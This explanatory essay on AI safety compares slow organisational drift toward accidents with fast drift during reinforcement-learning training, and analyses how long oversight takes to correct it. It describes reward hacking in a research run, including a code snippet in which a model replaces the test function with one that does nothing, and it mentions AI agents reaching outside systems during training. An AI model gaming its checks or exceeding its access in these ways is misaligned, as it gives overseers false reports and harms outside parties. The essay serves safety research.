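# When AI systems drift toward unsafe behaviour faster than people can correct them

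## What is drift toward the limits of safe operation, and what is its counterpart in training?

In safety research, drift is the gradual movement of everyday behaviour toward the limits of safe operation. Each step seems acceptable to the people who take it. A crew drops a check that has never caught anything, a manager shortens a turnaround time, and after some years the organisation works much closer to an accident than anybody intended. The limit is called the safety boundary, beyond which normal behaviour can cause an accident or serious harm. The margin is the distance left before that boundary.

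Drift in organisations is usually slow, which gives people a chance to reverse it. Auditors visit, staff report near misses (events that came close to causing harm but didn't), and members of a profession revise their standards for careful work. AI developers now train many of their models by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and shifts toward the behaviour that scored well. It can make tens of thousands of attempts in an afternoon. The worry is that its behaviour can also drift, and too fast for the usual corrections to work.

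### Rasmussen's migration model

The standard account of drift is Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, had studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory and had become dissatisfied with how investigators explained accidents. They divided work into tasks, decisions and errors, and then found that somebody had broken a rule. Rasmussen thought this explained very little, because in practice nobody follows instructions to the letter. People who write rules cannot foresee local conditions, and workers juggle several tasks at once. Civil servants can even stop work without striking by obeying every rule. So after any accident an investigator can find someone who violated a formal rule by doing what everyone there normally did. Rasmussen wanted a model of the pressures that shape normal behaviour.

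The model starts from a space of possible ways of working. Goals and rules fix some things about a job and leave a lot open, such as the order of tasks or how many people to put on a shift. Each way of filling in those details is a point in the space, and the space has three edges:

- **Economic failure.** Beyond this edge the work costs more than the organisation can bear.
- **Unacceptable workload.** Beyond this one, people cannot or will not keep up.
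- **Functionally acceptable performance.** Beyond this one, control over the physical process can fail. This is the safety boundary.

Management pushes for efficiency, which moves the system away from economic failure. Workers look for the least effort, which moves it away from excessive workload. Together, these steady pressures move the system toward the remaining edge, the safety boundary, even though neither group is aiming at danger.

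The last ingredient is variation. Conditions change from day to day and people adjust and try things out, which Rasmussen likened to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. This gives people constant chances to find cheaper or easier ways of working. They keep the ones they find, which gives the variation a direction it would not have on its own. Rasmussen concluded that behaviour will "very likely" migrate toward the safety boundary, and that an accident may follow if crossing it is irreversible. This is a tendency, which counter-pressure such as a safety campaign can hold back.

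Rasmussen's model does not specify how fast drift happens. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to make the diagram measurable for engineers, and points out that it leaves open what to measure, what units to use for changes in behaviour, and where a measurable boundary would lie. The idea that drift is slow comes from the study of accidents. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a risk-engineering teaching page, describes drift as many small steps over an extended period, each small enough to go unnoticed. But the page adds that a complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another can jump toward the boundary once it has used up its slack.

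On the same teaching page, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that as many departures from procedure may precede a safe outcome as precede an accident, and that investigators use hindsight to pick out the ones that preceded accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher cited there, holds that variation normally leads to success, as people learn to handle uncertainty. If they are right, and they seem to be at least partly right, movement away from the written procedure is weak evidence that the margin has shrunk. An observer needs some independent idea of where the boundary is, but according to the page, the boundary is fuzzy in practice and can move.

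### Why layered defences hide the movement

Engineers protect hazardous systems with several independent defences, so that no single failure causes a disaster. A drawback of this strategy, known as defence in depth, is that when someone weakens one defence, the others still hold and nothing visible happens.

Rasmussen's example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the number of dead at 193. (The formal investigation, published that September, gave 188 confirmed deaths.)

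Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree, and most of its branches begin with decisions that were not about the bow doors. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies had routines that led to excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. These choices impaired the ship's stability. Operations managers had also transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the docking procedure changed. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns fostered unsafe habits during docking. The people who made these decisions worked in different parts of the business and acted at different times, each trying to do a local job cost-effectively.

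Each of these choices, taken alone, looked harmless until the day of the accident. A ferry with too many passengers, or one whose crew hurries the departure, still arrives if nothing else goes wrong, so the person who weakens a defence gets no warning. The safe limit for that person also depends on how much of the shared margin other departments have already used, which nobody can see from inside one department. Rasmussen concluded that under cost pressure such defences are likely to degenerate systematically, until some ordinary variation is enough to set off an accident. If a better precaution had blocked that particular trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

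This is why correction takes time in human organisations. The loss of safety margin has no visible consequences until an accident, so somebody has to look for it beforehand by piecing together information from several departments.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Most machine learning systems learn from a fixed dataset. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) explains that in reinforcement learning, the system interacts with an environment, and its experience becomes part of its training data.

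An episode, also called a rollout, is one attempt by the system at one task. The training environment is the task together with the software that runs it and scores the attempt. At the end of an episode, the software returns a number called the reward. The developer's program gathers a batch of episodes and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. Each adjustment is a training step, and a run consists of hundreds or thousands of them. The program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and the developer can later discard recent training and resume from there.

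Training adjusts a model based only on its score. If the model can score highly without doing the task, training strengthens that behaviour as readily as it strengthens doing the task. Earning a high score in this way, which the designers did not intend, is called reward hacking.

*Steering RL Training*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small and clean case. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming puzzles. To score an answer, the environment called a function named `run_tests()`, which held the test cases and raised an error if the answer failed any of them. The researchers left a loophole on purpose. The environment defined the tests first and ran the model's code afterwards, so if that code contained its own function called `run_tests()`, the new function replaced the real one. The prompt mentioned the function's name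 but gave no hint that replacing it was possible. A cheating answer could be as short as this illustration:

```python
class Solution:
    def solve(self, grid):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The replacement function does nothing, so it raises no error, and the environment gives full marks for correctness even though the puzzle remains unsolved. The researchers kept the real tests separate and counted an answer as a reward hack when it passed the model's version of the tests but failed the real ones.

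The figures from the run help explain how cheating went from rare to being the model's usual response by the end of training. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. The run had 200 training steps with a batch size of 256. If that means 256 attempts per step, the model would cheat about once every four or five steps at the starting rate. The training method, GRPO, makes 16 attempts at the same puzzle and scores each against the group's average. Suppose the puzzle is too hard for the model, and the only attempt to pass is one that replaced the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the cheat scores nearly four standard deviations above the average, and the 15 honest failures score about a quarter of one below it. The update strongly favours the cheat, which becomes slightly more common and so is reinforced more often in later updates.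 When the researchers trained the same model with the loophole closed, it hardly ever cheated.

The whole run made roughly 51,000 attempts and took about three hours on four graphics processors.

The loophole was deliberate, but the researchers thought it resembled mistakes people make when they build coding environments. They also presented part of the work at a machine-learning conference, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. Other test environments have similar loopholes. In *EvilGenie* (2025), the agent works in a folder that contains the testing script and can edit any file there. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model receives the solution file and the test file, must return both, and earns its reward if the test passes.

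Reward hacking also occurs when developers are simply trying to train a good model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of its own training, reports a tendency toward it in early experiments. Agents repeatedly looked up the published fix for a bug and based their answers on it, when the task was to work out the repair themselves. The developers later found many exploit paths that they had not seen during training and that their clean-up procedures did not cover.

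Training resembles Rasmussen's model in that variation and steady pressure together move behaviour wherever the constraints allow. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which learning systems exploited faulty physics engines, scripted game opponents and even the people helping with the experiment.

### The argument from timing

With both processes described, the argument that reinforcement learning outruns correction takes four premises and a conclusion:

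1. Human organisations drift toward the safety boundary over months or years.
2. The mechanisms that pull them back, such as audits, near-miss reports and changes in norms, depend on having that time.
3. A learning system in training gets through a comparable amount of exploration in hours or days.
4. The correction mechanisms keep their old pace.
5. So the system crosses the safety boundary before anyone acts.

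Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, though most of its steps are in print, the oldest from 1960. Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales". Wiener had in mind programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. People could in principle criticise and correct such machines, Wiener wrote, but the criticism might come long after it was relevant. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator, as long as it works through its data faster than the operator can follow, so that nobody knows when to turn it off until it is too late. The paper covers the third and fourth premises and the conclusion in a general form, but it lacks the comparison with a slower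 human process because Wiener did not discuss drift in organisations.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for technical research, describes a narrower version. While learning, an agent may take too many exploratory actions for people to oversee, or take them too fast for people to judge.

The second premise is closest to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which brings Rasmussen's work into the discussion of AI. The lesson it takes from Rasmussen is that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that operators can detect it by watching leading indicators. This lesson is optimistic, and it assumes that the indicators appear early enough for someone to respond.

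There is plenty of support for the fourth premise, but most of it is about parliaments and societies. Rasmussen had already noted that management and law lag behind technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities that improve from month to month with legislation that takes years, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that institutional responses may not speed up along with AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares accelerating technology to slowing down everything that does not accelerate with it, as if people had lived through the past century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. These claims are weak evidence about an engineer who is watching a training run and can stop it.

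Recent writers who apply drift to AI do not discuss how fast it happens. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* argues that if developers select too hard against particular measures of misbehaviour, models may drift in ways those measures miss. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is about drift in the companies that build AI. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply Rasmussen's migration and related ideas from safety science to the AI incidents of 2026, but do not argue that training shortens the timescale.

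The argument depends on each of its premises, and some of them look weak. The third relies heavily on the word "comparable". Fifty thousand attempts at programming puzzles, many of them near-copies of one another, are not obviously equivalent to any number of years in a shipping company, and Rasmussen's model has no unit for comparing them.

The conclusion also jumps from bad behaviour to danger. A model that replaces its tests on a rented computer has cheated but hurt nobody, and the safety boundary is about harm. The behaviour can cause harm only if a developer releases the model or the training environment leaks. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe several such leaks from May to September 2026, when AI agents reached other organisations' live systems while OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute was training or testing them.

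The fourth premise may be the weakest, because a developer can log every episode, halt a run overnight and go back to yesterday's checkpoint. The owners of the *Herald* could not restore the habits their crews had five years earlier.

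## How do organisations catch their own drift, and how long does it take?

Audits, near-miss reports and changes in norms all depend on somebody learning how the work is really going, and in hazardous industries that information must pass up through several levels. In a diagram by Rasmussen, operators watch the process, managers read logs and work reports, company executives get reviews of operations, regulators get incident reports, and governments get safety reviews and accident analyses. Rasmussen treated this arrangement as a feedback loop of the kind engineers build, and warned that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. For example, a regulator who hears only about injuries cannot respond when a safety margin shrinks but nobody is hurt.

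The levels also respond at different speeds, with legislation and regulation the slowest. When Rasmussen was writing, US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to develop adequate prescriptive rules, which tell a company exactly what to do (he took the figure from the legal scholar Michael Baram). Legislators partly got around the delay with a "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and leaves each company to work out how. The detailed rules can then change as fast as the company does, but the regulator has to judge safety largely from documents the company wrote about itself.

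### Audits and inspections

Auditors compare what people do with a written standard or with good practice elsewhere, then report to managers or to a body that can withhold a certificate. Their visits are often years apart. The World Association of Nuclear Operators aims to send a team of peer reviewers to each nuclear station about every four years, and airlines on the International Air Transport Association's safety register renew their audit every two years. If a bad habit starts at a random point in a two-year cycle, it will last a year on average before an auditor could see it. Managers then need time to act on the finding.

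Frequent reviews do not guarantee that an organisation will catch its own drift. Before every space shuttle launch, engineers at NASA, the American space agency, had to defend their judgements of risk in the Flight Readiness Review, a formal, adversarial process with four tiers. NASA still lost two shuttles, each with seven people aboard, to problems that engineers had known about for years and reviewers had let the shuttle fly with. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. *Columbia*, launched on 16 January 2003, broke up on its way home because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing.

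The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, attributes this to what she calls structural secrecy. The senior reviewers depended on the project groups for engineering information, and those groups, without hiding any problems, had already concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. Reviewers at each level then built on the conclusion they received from the level below. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge that conclusion, and they got their money and authority from the organisation they were meant to check. They heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

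The readiness review of 31 October 2002 shows how weak the checking could be. Earlier that month, a chunk of foam had come off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that join the shuttle to its tank, and gouged the foam on a booster rocket. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the slides defending the next launch included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam, but it had left out several known losses and had also counted the ramp on the other side, where nobody had ever seen foam come off. The Board reviewed the photographs, found two earlier losses that NASA had missed, and counted seven losses in 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

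### Near-miss reporting

People can report near misses without waiting for an inspection. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can file a report the same evening through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. But the people who can act on the report are usually elsewhere. They have to recognise that it matters, agree on a remedy and find the money, and any of these steps can take far longer than filing the report.

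On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Both pairs of aircraft were part of the same operation to protect Kurdish refugees after the 1991 Gulf War. The organisational scholar Scott Snook made the case famous in *Friendly Fire* (2000) as an example of "practical drift". As Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises the idea, central planners write general rules, local units find they cannot follow them all and still do the job, and each unit settles into workarounds that nobody reports to the centre.

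*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) describes several arrangements of this sort. The operation's rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawk helicopters went so often to a town just inside the zone that they had an official exception, but nobody had mentioned it to the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on a separate radio frequency. The operation's commander had heard this described as a safety measure, since their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment. But the fighter pilots had orders to switch to a plain radio mode when talking to several other types of aircraft, and the Black Hawk was not on the list.

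Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, they had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them an unacceptable number of times, and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. This account is second-hand, as Leveson and colleagues take it from a book by the mother of one of the officers who died. If it is accurate, the complaint was exactly the kind of report a near-miss system is meant to collect, and it reached people who could have acted on it. The Black Hawks got new radios after the shootdown.

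The O-ring records show a much longer delay. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 pressure test in which the two halves of a booster joint bent away from each other instead of closing on the seals. By that October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Ray then wrote two memos, which a superior signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979, but investigators found no reply.

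Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when it eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Managers did not report the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and nobody entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system the following year. When two more seals came back eroded in February 1984, staff made an entry but wrote that no remedial action was required. They had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test an O-ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Managers approved further flights on the basis of that 0.005-inch safety margin.

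In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the joints, and in May the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, sent a plan. The final response came in a briefing on 19 August 1985, about 15 months after the plan. The shuttle flew eight times in between, and five of those flights had eroded O-rings or signs that hot gas had blown past a seal. It flew another five times after the briefing before *Challenger*'s last launch. The engineers also could not read the condition of the seals during a flight, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so they learned how close the seals had come to failing only after a crew had taken the risk.

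NASA had a rule that should have prevented this kind of delay. If managers classed an event as an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of the organisation had to resolve it, or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this rule had weakened for foam over two decades. The correction mechanism had therefore drifted in much the same way as the problem it was meant to catch. After the first known loss of foam from the bipod ramp, in June 1983, staff closed the anomaly by repairing the shuttle's damaged tiles, and they recorded no correction to the foam. In 1992 NASA launched a shuttle before the foam anomaly from the previous flight had been closed, which had not happened before. After the loss of October 2002, managers did not declare an anomaly. They asked for a study by 5 December, then postponed the deadline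 until after *Columbia*'s planned return.

Near-miss reporting can also become less effective as it succeeds in preventing incidents. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that when a very safe organisation eliminates its minor incidents, people lose information they can get only from incidents and become less alert. One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident, so that there is always something to investigate.

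### Changes in norms

Norms don't operate on a fixed schedule. People learn from colleagues what is acceptable, and they enforce it by objecting, refusing to sign or declining to copy a shortcut. This can stop drift at its first step, before any audit. But norms can also shift along with the drift. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to regard as normal something that outsiders would find alarming.

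Vaughan describes how this happened to competent engineers who were following the rules. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which convinced them that they had found and fixed the cause. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while other damage recurred so often that it began to look normal for the shuttle. Every mission had anomalies, so problems with seals and foam did not stand out, and the engineers took each safe return as further evidence that the shuttle could tolerate them.

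NASA became far more tolerant of foam loss during the shuttle's first decade of flight. Its original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from some normal loss through heating. On the first flight, in April 1981, debris damaged the shuttle so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing *Columbia* to fly if they had known about the debris beforehand. By 1990 NASA staff were describing foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work to fit in between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions that had pictures.

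Vaughan and the Board agree closely about all this, but their accounts are not independent. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* credits her with writing most of the Board's chapter on the parallels with *Challenger*. The 1986 commission put more weight on bad decisions by particular managers. But NASA moved those managers or let them retire early, and the same pattern came back with different people, which strongly supports Vaughan's view.

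Managers can try to restore norms that have slipped. After *Challenger*, NASA transferred control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, started recording all anomalies so that staff could track trends, and let engineers into every level of the readiness review. It also brought astronauts into management and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. A new headquarters safety office was supposed to have direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency but never received it, and the safety offices at NASA's various centres still drew their funds from the activities they oversaw. Other changes took effect but did not last. Vaughan thinks ordinary forgetting may be one reason, but also blames budget and policy decisions by the White House and Congress.

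Marais thinks the emphasis on safety faded quickly, and describes a cycle in which it would fade again. An accident makes managers cautious. They then lose launches, money and scientific opportunities, and after enough of those losses the pressure is to be less cautious, until the next accident. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA employees received a screensaver that counted down to a construction milestone for the space station.

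Marais also explains why a safety programme can lose support even while it is working. Managers pay for it now and see the benefit only after a delay. They can close a gap between the safety they want and the safety they have by improving the work or by lowering the target, and lowering the target is quicker. Each time they lower it, the next reduction becomes easier to accept.

Rasmussen was similarly doubtful about campaigns for safety culture. They can maintain the safety margin, but only while they continually counter the pressures of cost and workload. Technical improvements that widen the margin may not last either, because people adapt to the extra room, as some drivers do when their cars get better brakes. Rasmussen preferred to find out where the safety boundary lies, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise near it. Working close to a visible limit may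 be safer than relying on a wide margin that will shrink unpredictably under pressure.

### Does slow drift give people time to act?

The argument from timing assumes that months or years of warning help to protect an organisation. In the three accidents, people had a good deal of warning:

| Drift | Early sign | Accident | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring damage | Booster joint opens in a pressure test, September 1977 | January 1986 | 8 years 4 months |
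| O-ring damage | First erosion in flight, November 1981 | January 1986 | 4 years 2 months |
| Foam strikes | Tile damage on the first flight, April 1981 | Early 2003 | Almost 22 years |
| Black Hawk shootdown | Helicopter pilots' complaint, October 1993 | April 1994 | 6 months |

Correction latency is the time from the first detectable sign of drift to when a correction takes effect. In each case, it was longer than the time available. Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board both comment on this, because a long run-up should give people more chances to intervene.

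The drift seems to have been hard to catch partly because it was slow, which removed the contrast that makes a problem noticeable. The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. By 1985 engineers were comparing the latest flight with a string of earlier flights that also had damaged seals, so it looked ordinary. Similarly, one of the main points in the foam argument of October 2002 was that 112 flights had produced no damage serious enough to threaten a shuttle.

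Marais offers another reason why managers wasted the time they had. They can measure performance, such as launches made or money spent, over a short period, but they learn about safety only indirectly and over a long period. Skipping a hazard analysis shows up as a saving within weeks. The resulting harm may not show up for ten years, and the decline in safety over a few weeks is too small to see. This explanation fits both shuttle accidents well, though Marais's diagrams of the process show where delays occur without giving their lengths.

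NASA could act quickly when a fault was obvious. Vaughan notes that it always halted flights to fix clear threats to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. In December 1988 cameras recorded debris hitting *Atlantis* 85 seconds into its flight, and on the second day in orbit mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. The shuttle looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. NASA switched to a better material for the part that had broken up, and considered the matter closed before the next flight. In 1997 a shuttle came back with 308 hits, compared with an average of 143. NASA opened an investigation, traced the increase to a change in the gas used to make the foam, and tested remedies over nine flights. The remedies did not work, and managers eventually accepted the risk. When cameras recorded foam hitting *Columbia* in 2003,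 after many more years of foam loss, managers declined to have the crew look for damage.

So people seem to respond more readily to a sudden change than to a gradual one, which complicates the argument about AI. If a model goes from almost never cheating to cheating in most of its answers within an afternoon, its developers can see a contrast that the O-ring engineers never saw, as long as somebody is measuring the cheating.

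Neither the 1988 response nor the 1997 response was an example of an audit or a reporting system reversing a long drift. Such reversals probably happen often, but they are hard to see in accident records because when inspectors catch a bad habit at an airline in time, there is no crash and no commission. These three accidents therefore can't be used to work out how often correction succeeds.

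## How can the speed of drift be compared with the speed of correction?

The claim that training compresses years of drift into an afternoon needs a better unit than attempts per hour, which counts a short answer to a programming puzzle as equal to a space shuttle mission. Few people would accept that. By the end of 2002 the shuttle had flown 112 times in less than 22 years. The Qwen 3 4B run in which a small model learned to replace its own tests made about 51,000 attempts in three hours, nearly 30 million times as many per hour.

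### Four units of exploration

Episodes are easy to count and give the most dramatic figures. In OpenAI's older work on games, hide-and-seek agents played many millions of rounds and found flaws in the simulated physics as they did so. The company measured the experience of its Dota 2 system in years of play per day. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning language model, at 5.3 million episodes.

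Those 5.3 million episodes produced only 10,400 training steps, because each step used 512 of them, 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The attempts in a batch run in parallel, so none can build on another's result. A crew that gets away with a shortcut on Monday can try a bolder one on Tuesday, but a batch is like 512 crews all working on the same Monday and then meeting once to revise the procedure. Drift needs a sequence of changes, each starting from the last, so training steps measure it better than episodes do. If each shuttle flight counts as one chance to change practice, the gap between the shuttle and the Qwen run shrinks from nearly 30 million to about 110,000.

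Clock time matters most for correction, because people take minutes or hours to answer an alarm no matter how fast the model is training. But it is a poor measure of how much a model has explored, because a developer with faster processors can finish the same 200 steps in half the time without the model exploring any more.

The last unit measures how far behaviour has moved from where it started. It is called KL divergence, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. For each output of the current model, divide the probability that the current model produces it by the probability that the starting model does, and take the natural logarithm. The average over the current model's outputs is the divergence, in units called nats. It is zero only if the two models behave identically. If an observer records nothing except whether each episode was a cheat, the formula is short:

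D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the old share of cheating episodes and p₁ the new one. A model that goes from cheating in 1% of episodes to cheating in 50% has moved 1.6 nats, and so has a ferry company whose crews go from skipping a check on 1% of departures to skipping it on 50%, however long the change took. Nats therefore seem the fairest unit for comparing how much the two have changed.

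KL divergence does not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. If a model goes from opening half its answers with a greeting to opening all of them that way, the divergence is 0.69 nats. The divergence is much smaller, about 0.06 nats, if the model goes from taking some disastrous action once in 100,000 episodes to taking it once in 100. Developers therefore still have to measure the dangerous behaviour itself to know how much margin remains.

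### How much does one episode teach?

Episode counts can also mislead because each episode carries very little information. When a model learns by imitating text, it gets feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, as Thinking Machines point out, it may write thousands of tokens and get back roughly one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates about three bits per token for most of a model's initial training on text, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens when it learns from long chains of reasoning. For the longest tasks, the figure could be less than one bit per million tokens.

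*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds that a pass-or-fail result carries its maximum of one bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At one success in eight, it carries 0.54 bits, and by the same formula it carries 0.08 bits at one in a hundred. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail, each score equals the group's average, so the attempts provide no signal for the update.

Thinking Machines tested the idea by training only a tiny add-on to a language model and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, and it learned as well as a full model did. At the same rate, the 51,000 attempts in the Qwen run delivered at most 6.4 kilobytes, or about two pages of plain text, so it is hard to believe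 that the model went through anything like an organisation's varied experience over several years.

But a model may not need much information to learn to cheat. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) begins with the question of why reinforcement learning works well on language models despite this arithmetic. One possible answer is that the model can already do most of what training rewards, so a few bits are enough to select it. Before any training, the Qwen model replaced or tried to replace its tests in 0.09% of its answers. Picking out a behaviour that rare takes about 10 bits.

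The Oxford Martin post tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills deeply but adds little breadth, which fits a trick like this one. The post also notes that its figures are upper limits, and that developers can provide more than one bit of information per episode by giving credit for partial success. Episode counts therefore probably exaggerate how widely a model has explored, but they are less misleading about how fast it can adopt a single shortcut it already takes occasionally.

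### The timing condition

A correction is in time if it takes effect before behaviour crosses the safety boundary. If m is the margin, v the speed of drift and L the correction latency, then behaviour reaches the boundary after a time m/v, and the condition is:

L < m/v

For the O-rings, m/v was a little over four years, counted from the first damage in flight, and L was longer. Training can shrink m/v to hours, but correction still works if L shrinks below it.

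Periodic checks add to L, by as much as a full interval if drift becomes detectable just after a check. When the number of checks is limited, spacing them evenly is not always best. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives a rule for placing them when error wanders at random and each check removes only part of it. If a check removes half the accumulated error, and longer drafts are no harder to review, the rule makes the stretch after the last check, where nobody will catch new errors, about half as long as the others.

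The condition also depends on where m ends, which should be the last point at which a correction still works. Rasmussen wrote that safety depends on how much room for recovery there is near the boundary, and on how abruptly people lose control there. A redesign meant as an improvement can make a system less safe if it reduces that room. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, notes that detecting a problem is useless if the response comes too late for safe intervention. It says designers should set a response deadline for every condition they monitor.

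In training, that point can be far off, because a developer can roll back even a model that cheats in every episode. But if the model has already broken into an outside system, rolling it back doesn't undo the break-in.

Measuring m and v is harder than defining them. Krasnovsky measured them for software that retries failed requests, with a limit on the share of attempts that could be retries. In two runs, retries made up 16.7% of attempts against a limit of 50%, so the margins were equal, but the share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20%, the margin shrank from 33 percentage points to 3, although the software's behaviour had not changed. Krasnovsky also cautions that the distance to the limit is not enough for a forecast, which would need a model of how fast and how persistently the system keeps moving.

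A good forecast helps because the response can start earlier. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a monitor that predicted a measurement a short time ahead did better than one that used only the current value.

### The human part of the delay

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. An overseer who cannot fix the problem passes it to somebody who can, which takes longer. Programs can do some of this work, such as scoring episodes and flagging suspicious ones, and they get faster as the developer's computers do, but the people who have to read the flagged episodes and decide whether to stop an expensive run do not. The human part can already take much longer than the automated part. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use as an example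 in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and people took about two and a half hours more to end the run.

Now suppose that everything the machines do becomes s times faster. The time to the boundary falls to m/(sv), and the machine part of the latency, Lₘ, falls to Lₘ/s. The human part, Lₕ, stays where it was. Multiplying the timing condition through by s gives:

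Lₘ + s·Lₕ < m/v

Faster machines have the same effect as slower people. Suppose a run would reach the boundary in 100 hours, and the response takes 10 hours of machine time and one hour of human time. People account for 9% of the latency, and the correction arrives with 89 hours to spare. If the machines become 90 times faster, the run reaches the boundary in 67 minutes. The machine part of the response now takes under 7 minutes, but the human part still takes an hour, which is 90% of the latency. The correction only just arrives in time, and any further speed-up makes it late.

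This assumes that people's response time stays constant, but it could get longer in a bad incident. Pistillo and colleagues note that a surge of flags can overwhelm a small review team. If an incident produces 5,000 flags and people review 50 a week, clearing the backlog takes almost two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

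Developers can also reduce v. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) proposes slowing AI coding agents so that people can keep up. It would judge each slowdown by how much work it delays, how much attention it demands, and what chances for oversight it creates. Those chances matter because an extra hour does no good if nobody has the information to use it. The proposal is about software projects, but the same trade-off applies to a training run.

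### Illustration (a): how quickly could anyone notice a jump?

Part of L is the time it takes to be sure that something has changed. Gary Lorden, a statistician at the California Institute of Technology, put this problem into its standard form in 1971. A detector monitors a stream of observations whose source changes at an unknown moment. It should raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change, even in the worst case, without too many false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on such problems to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

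The best detector for this purpose is a running score called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each observation raises the score if it is more likely after the change than before, and lowers it if it is less likely. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the approximation for its delay when false alarms are rare:

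delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D

D is the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the old, which is also the average evidence that each new observation supplies.

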